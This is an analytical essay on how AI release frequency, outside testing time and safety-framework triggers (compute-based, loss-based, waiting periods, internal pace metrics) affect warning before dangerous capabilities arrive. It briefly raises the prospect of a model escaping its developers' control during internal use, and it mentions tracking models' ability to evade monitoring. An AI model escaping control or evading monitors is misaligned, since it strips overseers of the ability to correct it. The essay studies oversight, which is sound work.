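With yearly releases, the public would go straight from today's model to a dangerous one. Switching from a release every two months to one every month changes much less. At 14 points a year, the switch halves the largest overshoot, but the company can still build the dangerous model after 8.6 months, and the public gets it after nine months instead of ten.

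### Subtracting the internal lead and the tests

Companies' internal models run ahead of their public ones, by about three months in one recent comparison at Anthropic. Outsiders also need time to test today's model before they know how close it is to the danger level. With a three-month internal lead and two weeks of testing, the time left shrinks as follows:

| | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
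|---|---|---|
| Until the public frontier reaches the capability | 8.6 months | 4.3 months |
| Until an internal model has it | 5.6 months | 1.3 months |
| Left after two weeks of testing | 5.1 months | 0.8 months |

If the growth rate doubles, the first figure halves but the last falls to about a sixth, because the internal lead and the testing time stay the same.

Whether to subtract the internal lead depends on the type of danger. Strangers could use a model to build a weapon mainly after its release, so the internal lead gives the company time to add safeguards. But a model could escape its developers' control, or speed up the research that produces its successor, as soon as the company starts using it internally. As Brinsa notes, a model can already be helping with that research while the public record ends with the previous generation.

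The example also assumes that someone knows the capability lies 10 points away. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody does.

### What small steps reveal

Frequent releases help outsiders notice when growth speeds up. If growth doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, scores rise above the old trend by about 1.2 points a month. Recent ECI scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so the gap takes about two and a half months to exceed that margin. With monthly releases, outsiders would see it after three months; with releases every two months, after four months; and with yearly releases, after a year. Even after three months, the frontier would already have risen seven of the ten points.

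Releases also produce evidence from public use. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and found its evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

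### Ten business days

Outside testers often get little time with a model before its release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It ran a few tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest in training a small language model, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic. That information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR calls its assessment preliminary.

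OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 28 launch days in 2025, or one every 13 days. A single team that spent two weeks testing each launch would need 392 days to cover that year, so it would have to test several models at once, skip some or rely on the companies' own results.

Some tests are also hard to repeat for every update because running them properly requires recruiting people and giving them time to work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, so that testers can measure how much the model improves the novices' success rate.

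More time doesn't help testers much if their access is limited. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, argues that the British government's AI Safety Institute seems to have had only shallow access to that model. The post warns that testers with shallow access could miss dangerous abilities that users later find, because users have much more time and can apply newer techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, let outside testers weaken or turn off its safety filters.

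A company can release models frequently and still test each one for a long time. If it finishes a model every month, it could test each for two months by running two sets of tests at once. That would require more testers and computing power, and it would lengthen the internal lead.

### Many small gains, no review

A testing rule that compares each model only with the previous one can miss a large improvement made in small steps. Suppose a rule requires a full review whenever a model scores at least five points higher than the previous release. A company that gains 14 points in one yearly release would have to carry out a review, but a company that makes the same gain in monthly steps of about 1.2 points would not.

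The solution is to compare each model with the last one that had a full review. The monthly company would then need a review at every fifth release. If its growth doubled to 28 points a year, it would need one at every third release. Under this rule, the time between reviews depends mainly on how fast capability grows:

time between reviews ≈ size of the trigger ÷ rate of capability growth

The same problem affects promises about individual launches. According to the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", but this was never a firm public commitment. A company could keep such a commitment at every launch and still move the frontier a long way in small steps.

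### The early triggers, based on effective compute

The first safety frameworks, in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks, tied some tests to increases in effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for them whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

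The table shows how often these triggers would require a test if effective compute grew tenfold or a hundredfold a year. The last column assumes that every tenfold increase adds 14 index points.

| Company | Trigger | Time between tests at tenfold growth | Time between tests at hundredfold growth | Index points gained between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 times | 3.6 months | 1.8 months | 4.2 |
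| Anthropic | 4 times | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 8.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 9.3 months | 4.7 months | 10.9 |

Splitting progress into more releases doesn't avoid these triggers if the company measures the increase from the last tested model. But if a model becomes dangerous after a gain of 10 points, a trigger set at a sixfold increase comes too late. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. This was sensible because effective compute estimated from pretraining loss mostly misses gains from reinforcement learning.

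Later frameworks start from specific dangers. The Frontier Model Forum explained in 2025 that developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The frameworks also set out how and when developers will test for these abilities, and how the results affect decisions about developing or releasing a model. This ties reviews more closely to actual danger, but each developer still decides when to test.

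### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's current policy, in effect since July 2026, includes a threshold based on the rate of progress itself. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects capability to grow twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

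A company can't avoid this threshold by making its releases smaller. But the threshold is hard to apply, because estimates of Anthropic's speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Anthropic said in a filing before its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

METR raised a similar concern about earlier models when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic denied in the public report that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but added in the private version, according to Brinsa, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

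METR's two conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold can be crossed well before a catastrophe is likely. The 113-day delay between July 15 and the publication of METR's review on November 5 is more worrying. At 28 points a year, the frontier rises almost nine points in that time, so most of the warning in the ten-point example would have been used up before the public learned of METR's disagreement.

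### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation that would apply to models before their release, for example by requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally. In the ten-point example, this would let evaluators study a model during the three months when the public can't see it.

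The legislation would also set a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days. During this time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic will try a 14-day version for every model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

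Forecasters have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these measures would delay later milestones. The first four rows come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and the last two from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
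| 60-to-90-day wait | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | The same two milestones | about 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

These delays are short because research continues with the best model whose waiting period has ended. If models improve by 28 points a year, a 60-day wait means working with a model about 4.6 points weaker than the newest one. With a 14-day wait, the gap is about one point. The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait, probably because slower research also delays each later model. All the estimates rely on one group's forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

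In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more positive about waiting periods but wants longer ones. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement.

A waiting period could help testing more than you would expect from the estimated delays. METR had 14 days with Mythos 5.1. The 60-day version of the waiting period is more than four times as long, and the 14-day version is the same length.

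The definition of a "much more capable" model also matters. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If a model had to beat its predecessor by five points to trigger the wait, a company could avoid it by improving its models in smaller steps.

### Shared limits based on loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The number of releases would make no difference, since a company could release any number of models with loss above the limit. Loss can also provide an early warning because, as Kaplan notes, researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

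If only loss stopped improving, growth would slow but not stop. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models gain about seven points a year from sources other than lower loss. If those gains continued at the same rate while loss stayed fixed, a ten-point gain would take about 17 months, compared with 8.6 months at 14 points a year.

Kaplan objects that the extra time could be shorter if companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. A limit on loss could therefore push companies towards a riskier way of improving their models.

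Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the limit. If the limit were suddenly lifted or one company broke it, those methods could produce a large jump in capabilities with little warning. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki has not named one. They think outsiders could build a shared test set fairly easily but would need skilled auditors to catch companies that manipulate their scores.

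Kaplan wants to combine several measures. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic will track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies. Progress is harder to miss with several measures than with one, but the companies would still have to agree on what happens when one measure crosses its limit and the others don't.

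### Measuring the pace inside companies

Some warning signs may appear inside a company before it finishes a new model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures:

- how much of its AI research AI carries out
- how well the company can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do
- how it divides its computing power between activities

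Anthropic published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators based at the company check them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that one of Anthropic's concerns is AI starting to make larger decisions, such as which direction research should take. A rapid rise in AI's share of these decisions could be a sign of faster growth months before a more capable model appeared. The sign is indirect, though, because AI can do more of the work without making research much faster.

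Anthropic regards computing power as one of the easiest inputs to verify, so limits could also be based on it. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, proposed thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as running existing models and developing new uses for them.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would directly limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Regulators would need to decide which work counts toward the limit. Companies would have a reason to relabel capability research as safety or product work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.
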